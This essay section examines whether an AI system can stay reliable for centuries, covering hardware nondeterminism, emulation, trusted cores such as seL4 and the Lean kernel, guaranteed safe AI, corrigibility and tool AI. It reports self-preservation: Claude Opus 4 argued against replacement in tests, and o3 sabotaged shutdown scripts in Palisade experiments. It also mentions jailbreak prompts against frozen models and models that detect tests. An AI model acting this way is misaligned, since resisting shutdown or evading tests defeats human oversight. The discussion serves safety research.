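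The arithmetic can also change from one machine to the next. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that different generations of chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently even with the same software.

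Rounding differences usually do no harm, because a model gives every possible next token a score, and rounding matters only when the top two scores are almost equal. But one different token can change everything that follows. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the same model, running on three different systems, was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The scores for "yes" and "no" were different on all three, and one system gave the opposite answer to the other two. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of chips and how many questions were processed together. The number of questions processed together depends on how busy a server is, and Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as calling this the main reason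 AI services give varying answers.

A model's test results can also depend on the program that runs it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveys 200 such programs and identifies the choice between them as a previously undocumented source of variation.

Engineers can fix most of this. Cooper and colleagues made the order of addition depend only on the size of the problem, and the main matrix calculations then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier solution. But an owner who wants the same AI in 200 years has to choose and record the order of addition now.

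### Emulation

Archivists have faced the same problem with old documents and games, and one of their remedies is the emulator, a program that makes one computer behave like another. It reads each instruction meant for the old machine, looks up what that machine would have done, and makes the same change to a simulated memory. In the 1990s Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued that libraries should use emulators to preserve digital works. Raymond Lorie of IBM later proposed writing software for an imaginary computer so simple that people in the future could build an emulator from a written description of it.

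Language models suit this approach rather well. Running one is mostly multiplication and addition, and Karpathy's microgpt shows how short a description of the whole procedure can be. The owners could store that description with the weights, a few thousand prompts and the model's exact answers. Anyone who later built an emulator could test it by running the prompts and comparing its answers with the stored ones, provided the description also specified how to round numbers.

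Emulation still requires powerful hardware. If Kimi K3 used only a tenth of its weights for each token, a person doing one multiplication and addition a minute without a break would need more than 500,000 years to produce a single token. People with bronze-age technology could repair the Clock, but they couldn't run a model from a plate of weights. An emulator can only reproduce what the owners stored. If an agent's scaffold calls a search engine or a bank's website, somebody also has to keep those running or build replacements that respond in the same way.

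### Goals that last for a trillion years

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could make some institutions almost permanent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. An institution run by AIs could avoid both problems. Instead of a written constitution, it could store a whole mind that understood and shared its goals, and use error correction to keep every bit intact. With copies in many places, that mind would survive local disasters.

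Such an institution would still have to learn new things, and learning might change its members' goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could restore the original mind from storage to answer questions about what the goals meant or to check whether working AIs had drifted, and then reset or replace any that had. They conclude that the institution could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

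This claim is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on demanding conditions. Somebody must first build an AI that has the intended goals, because error correction would preserve mistaken goals just as well. The institution also needs enough economic and military power that no rival could overthrow it, and it has to survive global catastrophes and any hostile aliens. For the institution to have even odds of lasting a million years, its risk of failure from all causes must stay below about one in 1.4 million a year. Error correction easily keeps the risk to the stored bits below that level, but there is much less evidence about the other risks.

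One objection is that an AI can behave differently in new circumstances even if its bits never change. Error correction works because a copy can be checked against the original file, but there is no stored answer for checking a preserved mind's decision in a situation that nobody had imagined. If its goals sat in a separate file, the institution could freeze that file and let the rest of the AI learn, but nobody knows how to separate them in a neural network. Restoring the original mind helps only partly, because it would have to learn a good deal about the new situation before it could judge it, and that learning might change its goals too. A defender can reply that the institution would discard the changed mind after one decision, so the changes wouldn't build up. That seems a fair answer to slow drift, but it doesn't address the risk that the original mind would misjudge the same new situation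 every time it was restored.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that something simple can last. The institution would need chip factories, power stations, defences and a permanent staff of AIs repairing one another. It would have an enormous number of moving parts, and it would last because it constantly maintained itself.

### Software that ages without changing

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how IBM's large programs grew in the 1970s, distinguished two kinds of program. Some, such as one that calculates square roots, have a fixed specification, and if they are correct now they will always be correct. Others, such as a payroll system, are part of human life, and their users judge them by whether they still help. Lehman's first law is that a program of the second kind must keep changing or become steadily less satisfactory. His second is that these changes make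 it more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Lehman based his laws on a small number of programs. Later studies of open-source software gave mixed support to some of his other laws, but mostly found that successful programs keep changing.

David Parnas, another pioneer of software engineering, described two ways a program can age in *Software Aging* (1994). Its owners may fail to update it as people's needs change, or they may let people who don't understand the original design update it, until nobody understands the program. Updating the program to prevent the first kind of ageing exposes it to the second.

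The Clock's job mostly stays the same, and so would the job of a frozen AI that proved theorems. The job of an AI that advised on tax or medicine would change over time, as would a superintelligence's.

Measurements of real models fit Lehman's first law. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) found that language models trained on text up to a certain date were worse at predicting text written longer after that date. Making the model larger didn't solve this. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested 128 combinations of a model and a data set, from fields such as medicine and finance, and found that quality fell over time in 91% of them. Some models held steady for a long time and then got worse quickly, so a few good years don't guarantee that a model will keep working well.

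These systems were much weaker than today's, and most of them couldn't look anything up. A frozen model with a search engine can read this morning's news, and a superintelligence might catch up on a century of news in an afternoon. This is probably the best reply to the charge that a frozen model goes stale. But the model loses what it has read when the session ends unless the scaffold saves notes, and both the notes and the library it reads from are moving parts.

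### HAWK

A frozen system can also become less safe because other people get cleverer. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. It relied on a puzzle about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker had to recognise that two lattices were the same shape seen in different ways.

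HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Straznickas and Weis (2026) used that symmetry to show that an attacker can recover a key of size n by finding the shortest steps between points in lattices of only n/2 + 1 dimensions. For the smallest version, this reduced the number of operations an attack needs from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

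Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

The HAWK signature scheme had a mathematical proof that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a particular puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof is still correct, but the puzzle was easier than everyone had believed. HAWK was therefore less secure than believed, although nothing in it had changed or broken. A proof about a frozen AI would have the same limitation if it relied on an assumption about what attackers can't do.

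The case is limited as a warning because no one was using HAWK yet and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close and the team had pushed efficiency one step too far. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Doubling the key length would keep HAWK secure but make it too inefficient to compete.

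AES, a more conservative cipher that NIST adopted in 2001, has held up much better. It scrambles data in ten rounds, and the same AI model made the best attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a seven-round version. Even that attack is impractical, because it needs 2^105 chosen messages. A design with a generous safety margin can go unchanged for longer. But AES does one precisely defined job, and nobody knows how to measure the safety margin of a general AI.

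Attackers with a copy of a frozen AI can test it for as long as they like, and a prompt that gets around its safeguards will keep working until somebody changes the weights or adds a filter. A fingerprint can detect accidental changes to the archived copy indefinitely, but it can detect forgery only until someone breaks the hash function. Researchers broke SHA-1, once the standard choice, in 2017 by producing two different files with the same fingerprint.

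### Freezing or updating

The owners of a long-lived AI therefore have to choose between a model that grows stale and one that keeps changing. Each change might introduce a flaw that nobody notices. Let q be the chance that an update does this. Suppose also that an AI which nobody updates becomes riskier over time, so that its yearly hazard rises by an amount a for each year since the last update. If the owners update every τ years, the average risk per year is

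q/τ + aτ/2

The first term gets smaller when updates are rare, and the second gets smaller when they are frequent. The total is lowest when τ = √(2q/a). With q at 0.001 and a at 0.0005, both invented for illustration, the best interval is two years:

| Policy | Chance of a century without a serious failure |
|---|---|
| Never update | 8% |
| Update every two years | 90% |
| Update every month | 30% |

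If updates come at the best interval, the yearly risk is √(2qa). Making each update 100 times safer therefore reduces the risk only tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and shortens the best interval to about ten weeks. With better checking, sensible owners would update their AI more often, and the checker, perhaps a small verifier that itself stays fixed, would have to work every time.

The formula assumes that the owners can update the AI whenever they want, but an AI that acts on its own might interfere. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred to do this by ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other options, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down.

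## Can a small, simple core keep a complex AI reliable?

The owners of a long-lived AI could keep updating it but leave one part unchanged. For example, a small program could check every action the AI proposes and block any that would break a fixed rule. The AI could then grow and change as much as its owners liked, since only the small program would have to work every time. This program is a trusted core, meaning a component that must be correct for the whole system to be safe. Engineers have built trusted cores for about fifty years, mostly to protect computers from their users. In 2026, AI models turned out to be very good at finding security flaws in them.

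### Economy of mechanism

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. A malicious user might exploit any mistake in the software, so the Air Force commissioned a study. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed putting all decisions about access in one component, the reference monitor. It had to be tamper-proof, check every attempt to use data, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

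Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, called this last idea economy of mechanism and gave a good reason for it. Most bugs show up in normal use because something that people want doesn't happen. But a mistake that lets someone read a secret file can go unnoticed for years, because honest users never try to open the file. Somebody has to find such mistakes by reading the code line by line, which is only practical if the code is short. Extra parts therefore make existing mistakes harder to find, which is a separate problem from the one the series law describes, where each extra part adds its own chance of failure.

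Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule allowed it. A mistake in such a rule will usually lock out somebody who should have got in, and who will complain. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mechanism nobody can logically defeat may give people false confidence in the system around it.

### A kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake there can undo every other protection. The designers of seL4 kept their kernel small by moving as much as possible out of it. It divides memory between programs, shares out processor time, passes messages and tracks permissions. Device drivers run outside it, like ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

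In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first full proof that a general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. They described the kernel at three levels: a short specification of what it should do, a more detailed version that included the data structures, and the C code. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the short specification allows. Security properties proved about the short specification therefore also hold for the code.

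Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every permission points to an object that exists. Student projects and an adaptation of the kernel for another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began its proof about that code. The proof uncovered another 144, or about one for every 60 lines. Many were typing mistakes, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

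Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The kernel is still fast. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned code, although the proof did not yet cover the fast message-sending code that seL4 used in this test.

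The proof also assumes that some things it doesn't cover work correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM chips, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, cache management, and the hardware. A device that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit would void the guarantee. The list has shrunk since 2009 because another tool now checks the compiler's output on some chips. But the proof that secrets don't leak still leaves out timing, so one program might learn something from how long another takes. Sison (2026) describes work on proving that seL4 can stop such leaks if the hardware provides the right features.

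A finished proof also makes the kernel harder to change. Klein and colleagues had already made several kinds of change by 2009:

| Change | Size | Work to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same behaviour | Varies | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New command that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
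| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change was small but took a lot of work because it broke several invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. The team had assumed that the kernel would create and delete permissions only under careful control, but now the kernel had to do both on the fly. But the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs, which account for many of the changes to ordinary software. A proved core therefore suits a job that stays the same for a long time.

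People now use seL4 in real products. The abstracts for this year's seL4 summit (seL4, 2026) cover satellite software, a small robot that soldiers can throw into a building, and ten years of projects at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker, argues, much as Saltzer and Schroeder do, that every component can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

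### A checker for mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If a proof combines "A implies B" with "A", for example, the kernel confirms that both As are the same statement before it accepts B. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so an enormous AI can search for proofs without anyone having to trust it.

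This arrangement had problems in the summer of 2026. On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug added little risk, because an attacker could use it only by running code alongside the kernel, and such an attacker already had easier ways to cheat. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it.

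In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, traces the error to how the kernel handles data types that contain other types. To check some of these, the kernel builds a simpler stand-in. If the original definition had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared from the stand-in, and the kernel never checked the value there. Someone could put nonsense in that position and get the kernel to accept a false statement, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

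The same file had also passed a second checker, nanoda, written by another programmer in a different language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had a different bug. The invalid proof was written in a form that both bugs let through. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design, an example of a common-cause failure.

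Lawrence Paulson concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. He created Isabelle, which uses an older approach that keeps the trusted part smaller. Only a few protected functions can create a theorem, and all other code has to go through them, so Isabelle doesn't need to store a complete proof for others to recheck. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replied in effect that independent checking still works, because fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file.

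De Moura is right about that file, but the usual calculation for redundant checkers doesn't apply to an AI that searches for a false proof both will accept. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a trillion. That figure assumes the false proofs arrive at random, but the AI can keep searching and needs to find only one.

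Flaws can also exist outside the kernel. On September 4, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard congratulated Anthropic because one of its models had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a project he was also working on. Five days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean approving a tiny, meaningless proof of the same theorem because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. kirancodes's *who watches the watchers* describes how a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could corrupt memory in a program built on a verified library. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that such programs need to run.

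Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checker itself. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Anything that con-leche's algorithm accepts is true in a standard version of set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless that theory contains one. Con-leche also executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler, the developers produced a second version in Rust, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same algorithm.

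The result still requires some trust in the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. An error in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if it happened to make the kernel accept this particular proof.

The new checkers were soon tested on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, volunteers had run it through the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported file that couldn't execute any code, which protected them from the kind of trick an attacker might have used in July.

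They also had to check that the proof was of the right statement. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that. People can still misread what a checker has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had approved the code could easily have assumed so.

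People who accept the Riemann proof therefore have to trust a small checker and a statement that takes only a few lines once Mathlib has defined its terms, but they don't have to check the 17 million lines in between.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Could the same arrangement work for an AI's actions? David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed something like it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three components:

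- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. For an AI that runs a greenhouse, the world model would include equations for heat and weather, and the specification might require the temperature to stay above freezing. The verifier might confirm that a heating plan has at most a one in a million chance of breaking that rule. The AI that wrote the plan could be arbitrarily complex, as long as it also supplied a proof. Legg's incompleteness result doesn't rule this out, because the proof concerns one narrow property of a plan, not the AI's general ability to predict.

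Much of the clear progress since then has been in reducing the cost of proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model that proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project without human help. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and its proofs, and estimated that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

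Savings of that size could make it practical to prove much larger programs correct. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel like seL4 would need about six person-years of proof. At that rate, a program as big as Codex, OpenAI's scaffold of 1.1 million lines, would need about 760 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. Philipp's figures would reduce this to between 19 and 38. But for most of the security software, Philipp's agents proved only that it would run without certain errors, and other tests or human reviewers had to find some of the defects. Proving that Codex always does the right thing would also require someone to specify what the right thing is.

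There has been much less progress on the world model, and an error there can easily outweigh a good proof. Say the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε according to the model, and that the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most δ. Then

actual chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the proof guarantees only that the risk is below about 1.0001%. Making ε a thousand times smaller would lower that bound by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

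Andrew Dickson's related objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that nobody has models of biology or society precise enough for such proofs to hold in the physical world. The problem gets worse as the AI gets smarter. To decide whether a new drug is harmful, the checker needs to predict what the drug will do in the body. If the AI understands the drug's effects better than the world model captures them, it may propose something that is safe in the model but harmful in reality, just as both checkers accepted the Collatz file even though it was false. A model detailed enough to prevent this might have to be as complex as the AI, and people couldn't inspect it line by line.

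Supporters of the approach reasonably reply that a checker can be much simpler than the AI if it can reject any plan it can't prove safe. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, so a checker could work this way there, though it would also reject many plans that would have been fine. Each rejection makes the AI less useful, but for a power grid that may well be worth it. In areas such as politics or psychology, where nobody has suitable equations, a strict checker would have to reject nearly everything. Researchers could ask an AI to build the missing models, but people would then have to trust a large model that an AI wrote. Some proposals, such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, use a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm instead of proving its absence.

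### Does corrigibility have a simple core?

Another way to avoid writing down everything people value is to build a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Several researchers think corrigibility is much simpler than human values as a whole. If so, developers might need to get only one fairly small thing right.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that developers might not have to make an AI perfectly corrigible, meaning open to correction. A roughly corrigible AI would want its developers to find and fix its remaining faults, including faults in its corrigibility, so it should improve over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspected that corrigibility had a simple central idea. The AI would reason as if it saw itself the way its builders do from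 the outside, as an unfinished machine that may contain mistakes they haven't noticed. Max Harms, also of MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Christiano about whether anyone can get a powerful AI to think this way. An AI that pursues almost any goal will do better if nobody turns it off. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if people shut it down, which has a 20% chance. Its expected score is 8. If it can disable the off switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 9, so it will disable the switch.

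Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined a possible fix in *Corrigibility* (2015). The developers could give the AI the same 10 points if people shut it down. It would then leave the switch alone, because it expects 10 points if it does and only 9 if it gives up a point to disable the switch. But it would also have no reason to maintain the switch. It wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a point to repair a broken one, and it would choose a design without a switch if that design used slightly fewer points. They concluded that the problem was still open.

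Harms's proposal avoids this conflict because the AI has no separate task to protect. It cares about finishing a job only because its owners asked for it and can still call it off. But companies train AI systems by rewarding them for finishing jobs, which could easily teach them to care about finishing for its own sake. The AI would also need to know who its owners are and when advice becomes manipulation, a boundary people have long argued about. Christiano's argument has a similar gap, because an AI that is wrong about whom it should listen to won't correct the mistake by listening more carefully.

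Experiments since 2025 show that the conflict can arise in practice, but the cause is unclear. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 out of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. They thought the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. In a later paper, Palisade reported that some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs.

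All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers didn't train them to have corrigibility as their only goal, so the results don't test Harms's idea directly. They do suggest that a simple instruction isn't enough to make a model reliably corrigible.

Even if Harms is right, corrigibility would be simple only in the sense of having a short description. A trusted core also has to be a separate part that people can examine. In a neural network, a tendency to accept correction would probably be spread across many weights and mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Nobody could isolate it and prove that it works in every situation, the way Klein and colleagues did for seL4. Corrigibility might still make an AI much safer, but owners would have to judge it by testing, and a model that detects the tests could behave differently during them.

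### What a core can guarantee

Whether a small core can guarantee something depends mostly on whether people can state it briefly in terms that the core can observe:

| Property | Can a small core guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| A program can't change another program's memory without permission | Yes, if the hardware and startup code work |
| A conclusion follows from the axioms | Yes, if the checker and the computer running it work |
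| An agent spends no more than $1,000 a day | Yes, if every payment has to go through the core |
| No secrets leak out | Partly, because of timing and other channels outside the model |
| A power grid stays within its limits | Only as far as its equations are accurate |
| An agent doesn't deceive or manipulate anyone | No, because nobody can define this precisely enough |

The guarantees near the top of the table could hold as long as someone keeps the hardware working and protects the core from changes. They would also hold after any update to the AI, since none of them depends on its weights. The owners could replace the whole model without redoing the proof.

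They still only limit individual actions, and a capable AI can combine permitted actions in ways that no rule covers. An agent that can spend only $1,000 a day may still be able to persuade an employee by email to spend $1 million. The owners could block email too, but each channel they close makes a superintelligence less useful for what they built it to do.

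## Would an AI limited to being a tool be simpler and last longer?

The owners could limit the AI to answering questions on a screen, leaving people to read the answers, decide what to do, and do it. That would make it a tool AI, and some researchers have argued since at least 2012 that developers should build tools instead of agents. A tool seems closer to Hillis's rules for the Clock, because it never acts on its own and its job doesn't require it to change itself. But it would need people trained to read its answers, and over several centuries they may be harder to supply than chips.

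### From a route planner to many services

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. On this account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent's program then carries out the action, whereas the tool's program shows it to the user, with its likely results and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

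Karnofsky also explained how a tool could improve without becoming an agent. A self-improvement process could run for a set number of rounds, stop, and produce a new tool. If more data would help, the tool could report what to collect and why. Both approaches need fewer moving parts because people do more of the work. Karnofsky allowed that some kinds of AI, such as an enhanced copy of a human mind, might not have separable steps. The steps may also be partly inseparable in a neural network, because the same weights produce both the plan and the description of it.

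Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaced the single tool with a large collection of services, such as translation, design and planning. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could reach superintelligent ability even if no part of it was a general agent. Drexler argued that a general agent would be more complex, because putting every ability into one system doesn't simplify the abilities or explain where they come from.

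Separate services fit the Clock's rule about separating functions, because an owner can replace the translator without touching the planner. The series law still applies to any job that passes through several services. Drexler's point about complexity has weakened since 2019. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, so developers no longer have to build each ability separately.

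### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) suggests that the part of an AI that acts could be quite small. It compares language models to forklifts. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the machine together. Similarly, many agents, human or artificial, could use the intelligence of a model that only predicts the next token.

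Barak, a computer scientist, estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, and called everything added later a light adapter. Prediction gets the most computing power because its training data already exist, whereas a model that had to act and wait for the outcome before each correction could never make trillions of corrections. Barak accepted that agents are useful and didn't dispute the writer Gwern Branwen's case that they outcompete tools. But if the adapter is light, builders could keep a huge predictor unchanged for a very long time and replace only the adapter.

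Soon afterwards, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, leading developers turned from scaling up prediction to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it does. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one predictor, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen data, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149.

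Since then, predictors have started improving quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's predictors have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Kaplan points out that measures of prediction leave out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

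Barak was probably right that most of a model's knowledge comes from prediction. But for a machine meant to last, whether the owners can remove the adapter matters more. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the same weights that hold the knowledge, so the finished model has no separate part to remove. The owners could keep a copy of the predictor from before reinforcement learning, but it would lack the skills learned later.

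### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Even an AI that only predicts text may not be a safe tool. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that a model trained to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing people makes the problem worse. Their alternative, Scientist AI, comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and is the most fully worked-out design for a superintelligent tool so far.

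The design starts by labeling the training data, so that "The Earth orbits the Sun" is entered as a fact, while a page from the Flat Earth Society is entered as a record that the society made a certain claim in a certain year. The predictor has to work out whether that claim is true. Asked about a statement, it gives the probability that the statement is true, which may be very different from what people usually say. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of theories and weighing each by how well it explains the data. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations, and the predictor averages over them.

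Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers, because such rewards could teach it to steer events. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers trained the predictor on the outcomes of its published forecasts, training would favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore fix the data before training begins, and later events can enter only as ordinary records for a later training run. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which removes another moving part.

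Any agency has to come from the scaffold, which is code that people can read and audit. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two probabilities using their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by 2.3. This guardrail withholds the answer when the rise reaches a threshold the designers chose.

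### What the safety bound covers

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even behind the guardrail. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. Since every predictor is in some band,

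chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors. To explain why R should be small, they imagine a chatbot that seriously harms the mental health of many users. To allow this, the guardrail might have to make 100 errors for each of 100 users, always in the harmful direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

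Bengio and colleagues describe that number as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number may still badly mislead readers, because one misconception could cause all 10,000 errors, which is the common-cause problem again. A predictor that wrongly treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless would misjudge every conversation that contained it. Bengio and colleagues can answer that their training has to include plenty of safety questions, so such a broad misconception would count as a large error and training would tend to correct it. But nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

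The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, several predictors interacting, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also measures danger against the ideal answer given the data, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. Someone has to check separately that many acceptable answers don't add up to a large harm. The paper sets requirements for the labelling stage but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

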